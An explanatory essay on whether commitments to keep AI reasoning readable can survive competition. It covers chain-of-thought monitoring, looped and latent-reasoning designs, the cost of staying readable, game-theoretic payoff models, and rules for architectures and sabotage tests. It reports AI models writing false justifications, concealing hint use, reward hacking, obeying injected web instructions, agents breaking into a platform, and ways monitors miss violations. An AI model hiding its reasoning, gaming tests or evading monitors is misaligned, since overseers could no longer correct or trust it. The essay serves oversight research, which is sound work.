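# Mechanisms that could make commitments to readable AI reasoning hold under competition

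## How AI models reason in text and how that can be lost

Commitments to readable AI reasoning are promises by AI developers to keep building models whose reasoning a person or another program can follow. Most leading language models now work through hard problems in writing, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Developers read it, mostly with automated monitors, to catch a model that is cheating on a task or about to do damage. But engineers also have designs that do more of the reasoning in internal numbers, which nobody can read directly, and these designs may turn out to be cheaper or more capable. If they do, a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day) could keep its promise and fall behind a rival that never made one. The reason models write out their reasoning determines what a rule, contract or law would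 have to protect.

### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vector through a series of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier in the text. One trip from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass. The model converts the vector from the last layer, called the final hidden state, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass with that token as the new input. Nearly all frontier systems do this with a type of neural network called a transformer.

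A transformer stores intermediate vectors from earlier positions, and later passes can read them, but layer ℓ at position t can read the state of layer ℓ′ at an earlier position t′ only if ℓ′ is lower than ℓ. The model therefore cannot send results from the top layer back to lower layers for more processing. The one exception, described in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), is the sampled token, which returns to the bottom layer but carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits from a state made of thousands of numbers.

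Suppose a toy model has three layers, each able to do one arithmetic operation, and a user asks it to start from 7 and repeat "double, then subtract 3" three times. The first pass completes three operations (14, 11, 22) and runs out of layers. Unless the model writes down the 22, the next pass cannot use it. At best, its top layer can look up the 11 and work out 22 again. If the model does write "22", the number enters the bottom layer as a token, and three more operations give 19, 38 and 35. An overseer sees 22 and then 35, and can tell which half of the calculation contains any error, but never sees the 14 or the 11. Real layers do not map onto operations so neatly, but real transcripts also show some steps and leave out others between them.

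In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) based a case for safety monitoring on this structure. They argued that a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. Only the first point follows from the architecture. Models write intelligibly because they first learned from enormous amounts of human text, but nothing forces the tokens to keep their English meanings. Korbak and colleagues also distinguished the *necessity* of writing out reasoning from the *propensity* to do so. On an easy task, a model may spell out its intentions from habit, and a monitor can use this, but a clean transcript proves little because the model could have done the work without writing anything. They left open whether the worst harms need difficult reasoning, though they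 thought many of them probably do, especially sabotage or self-copying that takes planning and must escape notice.

### What the text is good for, and what it leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The chain of thought is unusually rich evidence. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as easing the "black box" problem, in which people see an answer but not the process that led to it. Models that exploit a flaw in a test, or obey instructions planted in a web page, often write in their chain of thought that they are doing so. Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI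 researchers judged in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Investigators also use a model's written reasoning after an incident. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, much of what outsiders later learned came from the reasoning the agents left behind, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. The main alternative is to inspect a model's internal activity directly, which the same article says has produced scientific insight but few practical tools for supervision so far.

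A model's written reasoning is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It could be faithful but written in a private code that nobody else can read, or written in fluent English but made up to fit the answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about test questions, then looked at the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications and didn't mention that they had used the hints.

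Those percentages probably overstate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026, as Exame also reports, that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. However, in a simulated security exercise where AISI used one OpenAI model to monitor another, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of cases or explain why the monitor did worse, so the result is weak evidence for a general conclusion, and in other experiments the text has helped monitors. The exercise does show that a plausible explanation can lead a monitor to miss a violation it would otherwise have caught.

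Monitoring can still work when a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful. An overseer checking whether an agent is planning sabotage needs to see only the parts of the plan that the agent could not work out without writing them down, not a complete record of its computation. Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile because it depends on how companies currently build and train models. A developer can lose it by changing the architecture, by rewarding the model for how its reasoning looks or how short it is, or by making the model better at reasoning without writing out the steps.

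### Architecture: what passes from one step to the next

In a standard transformer, only the sampled token returns to the first layer. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, does the same but runs the vector through the same layers several times before sampling each token. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that applies its 22 layers twice, giving it the depth of 44 layers with the stored weights of 22. Ouro, a model from ByteDance, applies 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. The toy model above, looped twice, would finish all six operations in one pass and write only "35".

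How much this matters depends on the number of loops. Two loops lengthen the unwritten stretch about as much as doubling the number of layers would, and developers have been adding layers for years. Raschka therefore doubts that looping does much to hide reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses looping, has a depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The worry that Understanding AI reports is about later models that loop more aggressively. In one 2025 research design, whoever runs the model can control the length of the unwritten stretch by choosing the number of loops (8, 32 or 64, for example).

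Latent reasoning in the fuller sense does not use tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut and tested it on GPT-2, a small and by then old model. After the question, a special marker switches the model into a latent mode, in which its final hidden state becomes the next input in place of a word. A second marker switches it back to text. In the toy example, the model would pass the 22 forward as a vector, so the number would not appear in the text.

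The training method explains why such vectors are hard to read. Hao and colleagues began with ordinary written solutions and replaced the written steps in stages, using a fixed number of vectors for each step. They trained the vectors only to help predict the text that followed, not to encode the sentences they replaced, so nothing in training pushed the vectors to resemble English. On a logic task, the vectors appeared to hold several candidate next steps at once, whereas a written sentence would have committed the model to one. The researchers could still see part of the reasoning by making the model switch back to words midway.

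The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues sends back both the token and the entire top-layer state. If e is the vector for the token just drawn and h is the hidden state it was drawn from, the next input is

W_H h ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token only turns parts of it up or down. Yet the model goes on producing ordinary text at every step. For an overseer this is arguably more awkward than Coconut, which at least leaves a visible gap: the toy model could write "let me see" while the 22 went forward unwritten.

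Wang and colleagues note that their design does not lengthen the total chain of computation, since writing T tokens with L layers takes on the order of T × L sequential steps either way. But in a standard transformer the chain must pass through a readable token after every L steps, and in their design it need not. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of the longest chain of steps a model can take without passing through readable text, and because of this difference it distinguishes scaled-up versions of the design from even much larger models of today's kind. The change can also come late in training. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary method for about the first three quarters and only then introduced the feedback.

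There is little evidence so far that this design reduces how much reasoning models write out. The one-billion-parameter test model wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems, but Raschka notes that the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and that the experiment does not establish whether the shorter text was less faithful. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) argues more broadly that monitorability depends more on the structure of the task, and on access to the model's internals, than on whether the reasoning is explicit. If that is right, latent reasoning need not end monitoring, but it would still change who can do it, because probing a model's internal states requires access to the model, while anyone can read a transcript.

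### Rewards for how the reasoning looks

Training can make a model's chain of thought unreliable even if the developer keeps the standard architecture. Reasoning models learn largely by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and are rewarded for good results. In its simplest form, the reward depends only on the final result, so the chain of thought can contain anything that helps, including an admission that the model is about to cheat. If the developer adds a penalty whenever a monitor finds such an admission, but the tests still reward successful cheating, the model scores best by cheating without mentioning it.

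Many demands on the reasoning text are harmless. A model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still state that it plans to cheat. A reward becomes harmful when the model cannot score well on its text while describing the work that earns it a high score. A reward for brevity can have this effect even without a monitor, because the model learns to abbreviate or skip steps an overseer needed. Korbak and colleagues add some less direct pressures. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please human raters may also change the reasoning to please them. Showing the reasoning to users gives the company a motive to make it look safe. Even rewarding only results is risky, because it gives the model no reason to keep reasoning in legible English.

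Developers sometimes apply such pressure by mistake. OpenAI accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some of its models, then investigated and concluded that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Some damage of this kind looks repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, one by compressing it and another by training against a monitor. Further training that rewarded text for being informative about the model's own output improved monitorability in all three.

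Korbak and colleagues did not want developers to treat the current form of the chain of thought as fixed. Some ways of supervising reasoning might improve models' behavior enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, and a firm promise never to interfere with the chain of thought would rule those out too.

### Growth in what a model can do without writing

The necessity argument applies only to tasks too long for a model to complete without reasoning in text, and that threshold has risen. AISI measured it by having models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

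Researchers call this no-CoT capability, and it seems to grow with ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that it improves as a model's perplexity falls, meaning the model gets better at predicting text during pretraining. Some architecture changes raise it further. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also harm monitorability by making models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The researchers call no-CoT capability and this control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their text as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill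 and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Shorter reasoning is not always a loss. Raschka compares a capable model to a well-prepared student who needs less scratch paper in an exam because fewer attempts go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger Sol for similar results, and few people would call Sol that much less interpretable. The student comparison is fair for mistakes and backtracking, which an overseer can usually do without, but it is less reassuring about intentions. Once a plan fits inside a single forward pass, the model writes it down only out of habit. This can happen with a standard architecture, even if the developer never rewarded the model for how its reasoning reads.

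## What readable reasoning costs and when a developer gains by dropping it

If an unreadable design would do the same work for less money, or better work for the same money, a developer that stays readable gives up that saving or improvement. This loss is the monitorability tax, a phrase OpenAI researchers used in December 2025 for both extra computing and lost capability. A developer can often choose whether to spend more to maintain its model's performance or sell a slightly worse model without spending more.

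The developer bears this tax, but much of the benefit goes to other people. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in which everyone might be better off if all developers kept monitorable designs, yet each may drop them for fear of losing to the others. They argue that whether the remedy should be company pledges, national rules or international agreements depends on how the tax compares with the benefit to society. The size of the tax is uncertain, partly because it takes several forms.

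### The forms of the tax

The most visible expense of readable reasoning is extra inference computing, the computing used to run a finished model. Every token of written reasoning takes a forward pass, so when a model writes 10,000 tokens before answering instead of 1,000, it costs roughly ten times as much to run and the user waits longer.

A developer may also have to give up some training methods. Rewarding short reasoning would directly cut the inference bill, but it would also remove steps an overseer needs. In its report on OpenAI's November 2026 study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, Inc. Russia lists the drive to save compute among the causes of less transparent reasoning.

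Reinforcement learning seems to have done little damage to monitorability so far. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, though two runs are too few to rule out damage at much larger scale. Such training can also give models more control over their reasoning, but Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November study's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

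Giving up certain architectures could set a developer back far more. OpenAI's recent architecture change, which is reportedly looping, seems to make its models more capable, according to Understanding AI. A developer that ruled out such changes would forgo that gain in every model it trained.

Finally, keeping reasoning readable can delay releases. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet them. Those requirements also cover containment and alignment, so only part of the delay is due to monitorability. A company can make up for slow inference by buying more chips, but it cannot recover the months in which a rival sold a better model.

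Switching to an opaque model also has costs. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and its researchers call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. Such a company would have to build a substitute before it could deploy an opaque model with the same confidence. The tax is the efficiency gain minus the cost of that substitute, so it is smaller than a comparison of running costs suggests.

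### A smaller model that writes more

OpenAI's December 2025 study is the most direct measurement of the extra inference compute that readable reasoning requires. OpenAI trained a family of models that grew deeper and wider as pretraining compute increased by a factor of 100. It gave each model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at many levels of reasoning effort. It measured capability as the average pass rate on graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition and programming contest problems.

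The study measured monitorability with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. Some evaluations change the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behavior changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. In a third group, the monitor predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The study plots a score called g-mean², which in its usual form multiplies the share of positive cases a monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

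At equal capability, a smaller model writing at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger model writing little. The researchers had expected something like this, because a larger model does more computing per token and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. A developer about to deploy a large model at low effort could instead deploy a smaller one at high effort, which would use more computing. The smaller model would be slightly less capable than the large model given the same extra computing, but much easier to monitor.

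The trade works when the large model is running at low effort, because a smaller model can then catch up by writing more. On the hardest tasks, with the largest model already at full effort, there may be no smaller model that can match it, however much it writes. A developer could then accept the trade on routine work but not on the work that puts it ahead of its rivals.

The measurements are also rough. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability deviated noticeably from the trend. Their capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar work. They also did not count the time users spend waiting.

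Follow-up questions can make a model easier to monitor with less extra computing. After a model had answered, researchers asked it something like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. Monitorability improved on average across four OpenAI models, especially at low reasoning effort. It improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up. A developer can ask these questions only in the cases it wants to inspect, but the method still depends on a model that reasons in text.

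OpenAI's November 2026 study linked lower perplexity to unwritten reasoning. This is harder to avoid than the effect of looping layers, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. A developer could refuse to loop its model's layers, but it couldn't build better models without lowering perplexity. A competitive company therefore wouldn't sign a commitment that could prevent this part of the decline in readable reasoning.

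OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability to its greater capability, not to recurrent depth (looping), but *astra is hard to monitor* questions that explanation. If OpenAI is right, giving up looping would have made the model less capable without making its reasoning much more readable. draganover wants every frontier lab to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' ability to work without written reasoning varies with perplexity. Outsiders could then check whether a looped model does better without written reasoning than its perplexity alone predicts.

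### Looped models against ordinary ones

A model that applies its layers N times does about N times as much computing per token, in both training and use. Outperforming an ordinary model with the same number of stored weights is therefore weak evidence that the design is better. The fair comparison is with a larger ordinary model that takes as much computing to train.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran a careful version of this test. They trained 116 small models that passed through a shared block of layers one, two, four or eight times. Every model applied 20 layers in all, so more looping meant fewer distinct layers. Across six computing budgets, they fitted a formula in which a looped model has an effective size of

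N_once + r^φ × N_rec

Here N_once is the number of weights the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number inside the loop, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, repeating a layer would help as much as adding a new one, and if φ were 0, repeating it would not help at all. The measured value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At four passes, a looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary model with 580 million but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with 1 billion.

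In that setting the monitorability tax on architecture is negative, because a developer that keeps ordinary layers gets a better model for the same money. The gap remained when the researchers compared a four-pass model with an ordinary one at about 20 times their largest original budget. But the result depends on the looped model's design. Adding hyperconnections, which carry parallel streams of information between passes, raised φ to 0.65, and some two-pass models then matched or beat ordinary ones. The formula also concerns how well a model predicts text. On mathematics word problems and simple reasoning tasks, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, so their work does not settle whether looping helps with reasoning.

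Looping did better in a larger experiment. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model that has 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for any token, with a looped model that has 20 billion weights, 2 billion of them active. Both were trained on 800 billion tokens. The looped model's average score on eight benchmarks was lower at first, but it passed the ordinary model's after about 600 billion tokens and stayed higher. Looped models also did better at four smaller sizes.

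The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gao and colleagues matched the models on measured training time, not on the number of arithmetic operations. Their looped model stores fewer layers, which frees memory during training and lets each chip process larger batches. They used the time saved to make the looped model wider and deeper, and they estimate that its layers do about 42% more computing per token than the ordinary model's. A looped model can thus perform worse than an ordinary one given the same number of operations, yet better given the same training time on real hardware. The memory saving applies to training, however, so the advantage may shrink or vanish when the company runs the finished model for customers.

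The case for looping is stronger on mathematics. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German experiment in which a 12-layer model, allowed to repeat each layer up to three times, beat a 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation by 6.4% on mathematics benchmarks. Looping barely helped with everyday knowledge, which a model has to store in its weights. The models had only about 200 million weights, far fewer than any model a frontier developer sells, but the result matters for oversight because the gains appear on multi-step problems, where an overseer most wants the steps in writing.

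In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), which tests training on limited data, a looped model scored 76.16 on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgment. That was 5.36 points higher than a 48-layer ordinary model with the same inference compute. Most of the gap reflects a decline in the ordinary models, whose scores fell from 75.21 to 70.80 as they got deeper, even though the deeper ones fitted their training data better. The looped model scored less than a point above the shallowest ordinary model.

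How much looping future developers will want is also uncertain. *Parcae* (2026) reports that, for models with a fixed number of weights, the best number of loops grows with roughly the 0.4 power of the training budget. Ten times the computing would then call for about two and a half times as many loops, and so for longer stretches of unwritten reasoning. But fixing the number of weights favors looping, since the developer cannot spend the money on a larger network, and Schwethelm and colleagues point out that each loop adds to the computing needed to run the model. When Gao and colleagues compared extra loops with extra layers, the second pass brought the largest marginal benefit, and they stopped at two.

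All of these looped models still write tokens. None of the comparisons tests a model that replaces written reasoning with vectors, as Coconut does, against an ordinary model that uses the same amount of compute. That replacement would do the most to end monitoring through text, and we can only guess how much developers would gain from it.

### Guesses about latent reasoning, and what they mean in money

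The IAPS researchers informally asked a miscellaneous group of technical people in AI safety to guess how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The median respondent's central estimate was ten times as efficient, but the answers varied enormously. The respondents had no frontier latent model to examine, and they were not a representative sample. One of the researchers also guessed that coordination would probably fail if the gain exceeded about threefold.

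If latent reasoning is k times as efficient as readable reasoning, a developer that switches can produce the same output with 1/k of the computing and save 1 − 1/k of its spending on reasoning. That is 17% at k = 1.2, 67% at k = 3 and 90% at k = 10. If reasoning makes up half of a company's computing costs, a threefold gain saves it about a third of the total.

A developer can't save more than its whole bill, and at k = 3 it already saves most of it. But a developer with a tenfold advantage would be unlikely to stop at saving money. It could run ten times as much reasoning without spending more than before, and perhaps sell work that no readable model could do at a price customers would accept. At high values of k, the saving is therefore a lower bound on what the developer gains.

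### Secret switching and open exit

A simple model shows what it would take to outweigh such gains. It is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a developer has promised to keep its models readable and is considering a secret switch that would gain it an amount g each quarter. In any quarter, others catch it with probability p. It then pays a penalty F, such as a fine or damages, and loses cooperation worth L, perhaps because its partners stop sharing safety research or abandon their own restraint. Switching pays if

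g > p(F + L)

If g is $200 million and p is 0.2, cheating is profitable on average unless F + L reaches $1 billion. The threshold is the same over a longer period. With a one-in-five chance of discovery each quarter, a scheme lasts five quarters on average and earns $1 billion before the developer pays once and has to stop. Doubling p to 0.4, for instance through better inspections, would halve the required sum to $500 million.

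A developer can also publicly withdraw from the commitment. Everyone then knows, so p equals 1, and the developer gains by leaving if g > F + L. Better detection cannot prevent this, because the withdrawal is already public. Many voluntary commitments set no penalty for withdrawal, so F is zero and only the value of cooperation gives a member a reason to stay.

Suppose the developer spends $1.2 billion a quarter on reasoning. The amounts it would have to stand to lose are then:

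| Efficiency gain k | Share of bill saved | Gain g per quarter | F + L to deter secret switching at p = 0.2 | F + L per quarter to deter open exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | $200 million | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 3 | 67% | $800 million | $4 billion | $800 million |
| 10 | 90% | $1.08 billion | $5.4 billion | $1.08 billion |

The sums in the last column look smaller, but the developer must face them every quarter it uses the new design. A single $1 billion fine would be a weak deterrent to open exit, because a developer gaining $200 million a quarter would earn it back in five quarters and keep all later gains. The penalty has to continue to deter a developer that is willing to leave openly, for example through lost access to customers or chips.

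The inequality also treats L as fixed, but L probably shrinks as g grows. A developer that expects opaque models to put it far ahead has less use for its partners' research or goodwill, so cooperation is worth least to the member with the strongest reason to leave. Slow enforcement similarly weakens F. A penalty that arrives after years of litigation matters less to a company than money earned now, and it may hardly matter to one that expects to dominate the market by then.

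### When developers would comply if they trusted each other

Under competition, a developer's gain from switching depends on what its rivals do, which the discussion so far has left out. Suppose two developers each choose whether to keep their reasoning readable or switch. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, where higher is better. The last column subtracts an expected penalty of 1.5 whenever that developer switches.

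| Outcome | No penalty | Expected penalty of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay readable | 3 | 3 |
| It switches and the other stays | 4 | 2.5 |
| It stays and the other switches | 0 | 0 |
| Both switch | 2 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other developer stays, switching earns 4 instead of 3, and if the other switches, switching earns 2 instead of 0. Each developer therefore switches regardless of what it expects its rival to do, and both earn 2 when they could have earned 3 by staying. Proof that the rival is complying wouldn't change this, because switching would still earn more.

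The penalty turns it into an assurance game. A developer that is sure the other will stay now prefers to stay too, since it gets 3 from staying and 2.5 from switching. If it is sure the other will switch, it still prefers to switch, since it gets 0.5 from switching and 0 from staying. If it thinks the other will stay with probability q, it can expect 3q from staying and 2.5q + 0.5(1 − q) from switching, so it stays when q is above one half. Both developers could therefore want the industry to keep its reasoning readable and still switch, because each doubted that the other would stay.

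With these payoffs, an expected penalty below 1 leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, and one above 2 makes staying the better choice whatever the rival does. Between 1 and 2, the developers are in an assurance game, where the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only by catching violations so that they can be punished, and it fails if the punishment is too small. In the assurance game, reliable evidence that the others are complying can be enough without a larger penalty.

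An assurance game can also arise without penalties, because readable reasoning benefits the developer that keeps it. The developer can catch its own agents damaging its systems, or find out why a product failed. These benefits may outweigh a small efficiency gain from dropping readable reasoning, as long as no rival is pulling ahead. The published comparisons of looped models found small or negative gains, which fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. A tenfold gain would fit it badly. Every developer might then prefer that all of them drop readable reasoning, while the public would bear the added risk.

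Developers also have to choose without knowing which game they are in, because each can test latent designs privately. Rivals cannot tell whether a company has found a gain of 1.2 or of 3, and each may suspect the others of having more reason to leave than they admit. Commitments are also harder to keep in larger groups. If a developer would lose its market to even one defector, and each of its ten rivals has an independent 93% chance of staying, the chance that all ten stay is only about 48%. Under the payoffs above, that is slightly too low for the developer to keep its own promise.

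## What a commitment should forbid: architectures or poor monitoring results

Developers can tell whether their rivals are keeping a promise only if the promise defines what would break it. A pledge to "keep reasoning legible" is too vague for that. For example, GPT-6 Astra writes its reasoning in ordinary text but reportedly loops its layers, and Redwood Research notes that it is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than OpenAI's earlier models. A rival could call either the looping or the poorer monitoring results a breach, and OpenAI could answer that the model still reasons in English. Without an agreed definition of a breach, nobody could settle the dispute or enforce a penalty.

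A more precise promise can be an architecture rule, which restricts how a developer builds its models, or an outcome rule, which requires finished models to meet a standard in tests. The choice determines when disputes arise, what evidence settles them and which kinds of lost readability the promise covers.

### Testing whether monitors still catch sabotage

One outcome rule that safety researchers debated in 2026 would let a developer use a model inside the company only if the model fails at sophisticated sabotage when monitored. Developers' safety arguments already rely on a similar claim, that current models cannot carry out such sabotage without discussing the details in their chain of thought, and the rule would make that claim a condition of use. Testers give the model an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, push it to do its best at both, and check whether a monitor of similar capability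 notices the harmful one. The test measures what the model could get away with, regardless of what it would do by default.

The monitor may use any method the developer relies on in practice, including inspection of the model's internal states, so people who disagree about latent reasoning could accept the same rule. Google DeepMind researchers have argued that they can often work out what the internal states encode in DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole passage of text in parallel and carries unwritten information between rounds. Redwood Research cites that work but doubts that such methods can fully replace reading the chain of thought, and expects them to work less well on larger models. Under an outcome rule, a developer that trusted its methods could use them and see whether they caught the sabotage.

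The rule also applies no matter what makes a model harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models reason better without writing out their steps as their perplexity falls, which no limit on architecture would prevent. A sabotage test would detect the change once it helped a model evade its monitor. The developer could then improve the monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. If it could do neither, it would have to keep the model out of use, so the rule caps capability whenever monitoring falls behind.

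It is hard to decide how far testers should push the model to evade the monitor. If they merely ask it to, it may fail for lack of practice, or fail on purpose. If they train it at length against one particular monitor, it may learn to beat that monitor in ways it would never have discovered otherwise, and hardly any model would pass. The proposal is to apply roughly as much pressure toward evasion as the model would realistically face in its actual training. That is sensible, but it leaves an important judgment to the developer, which knows the most about its training and has the most to lose from a failed test.

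### Why the timing matters

Supporters of architecture rules object that an outcome test comes too late, after the developer has paid for the training run and when people who have worked on the model for months want to use it. The same company would have to decide whether the testers pushed hard enough and whether simulated results are good evidence about real work, and it would face the same dispute with every new model. Undoing an architecture change means retraining the model at enormous expense, so the company would be tempted to train the model a little more until the score improved, or to declare that its monitor had become good enough.

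Extra training can repair poor monitorability. Bakker and Anwar tested a method that needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples, and it helped monitors predict unsafe answers even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. But the degraded models in their study had lost monitorability through training, not through an architecture that let them carry reasoning forward without text. An outcome rule that allowed repairs would need to require new tests afterwards, including some that the repair had not targeted.

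Tests also cover only the behaviors somebody thought to test. A person reading a transcript may notice a motive or a misunderstanding that no test covers, and a good score on known kinds of sabotage doesn't measure what is lost when nobody can read the reasoning. Some researchers also worry that latent reasoning would make scheming itself more likely, which a test of concealment would not show.

Harm may also appear too slowly for a test to isolate. Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation of ordinary models can handle problems 1.5 times as long without written reasoning, and that a new architecture raises this to 1.8 times. After one generation the new design is 20% ahead, which testers could easily attribute to noise or a better training set. After three generations it is 73% ahead. By then the developer has built its software, hardware plans and research program around the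 new design.

Defenders of the outcome rule answer that clear evidence of harm makes a design easier to withdraw, and that engineers are less willing to give up a promising idea on suspicion alone. This is persuasive when a design does obvious damage at once. If a new model can suddenly plan a theft without writing anything down, its developer will probably want to fix it. The argument is much weaker for a slow decline, and nobody can know in advance whether a new design will cause sudden damage or a slow decline. For full latent reasoning, the case for deciding before training therefore seems stronger, because a company has least to give up before it has invested in the design.

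A commitment can forbid both certain architectures and poor monitoring results. The architecture rule would settle the clearest cases before anyone spent money on them, so less would depend on the later tests. The tests would catch losses of readability that architecture does not cause. Schulz (2025) describes a safety case that suggests what those tests would need to establish. The developer would show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it cannot use its chain of thought, and that monitoring would detect any dangerous capabilities it gains by using one.

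A softer version of the outcome rule replaces the pass mark with a duty to publish the results, perhaps after an outside body has approved the methods. The developer then has less reason to fight over each test. This version also allows tests that are informative but too unreliable to justify blocking a model, such as asking investigators to find a fault that another team planted.

### Measuring how much a model can do between readable points

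An architecture rule needs a quantity that a developer can work out from a design. The number of layers doesn't work well because engineers have no fixed definition of a layer, and a new architecture may not have anything that clearly counts as one. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use a measure from computational complexity theory. They break a model's computation into elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, and define depth as the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before it. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

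A network of such operations is called a circuit, and many different circuits can compute the same function f. The depth of f is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of ( max over paths P in C of length(P) )

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate opaque serial depth by first marking some points in the computation as readable, including the model's inputs and outputs. They then apply the formula to each stretch from one readable point to the next and take the largest result.

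Because the formula takes the minimum, a developer cannot lower its figure by renaming layers or raise it by writing inefficient code. A gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input would compute any function in very few steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the circuit's size relative to the number of weights in the model. Redwood Research allows at most 10²⁶ operations and rules out substituting a shallower model that merely matches the original's test scores.

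Complexity theory gives some reason to think that a depth limit would restrict planning. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve certain planning problems that longer computations can solve in a reasonable time. But these results describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so they don't establish a specific depth, such as 10,000 or 100,000, at which a model becomes dangerous.

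The count depends even more on which points are marked as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. Testers can check whether they can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, or they can look at what the developer trained that information to do. The first method requires a model that already exists, so an architecture rule has to rely mainly on the training history.

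Redwood Research set three conditions based on the training history. The model must first have learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as prose, code, images or audio. It may use only tokens that got their meaning from that early training, apart from a few markers with a fixed purpose. This second condition excludes the vectors that Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer pass forward, and abstract chain of thought, which gives the model new tokens with no link to human language. Finally, the developer must not change the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data.

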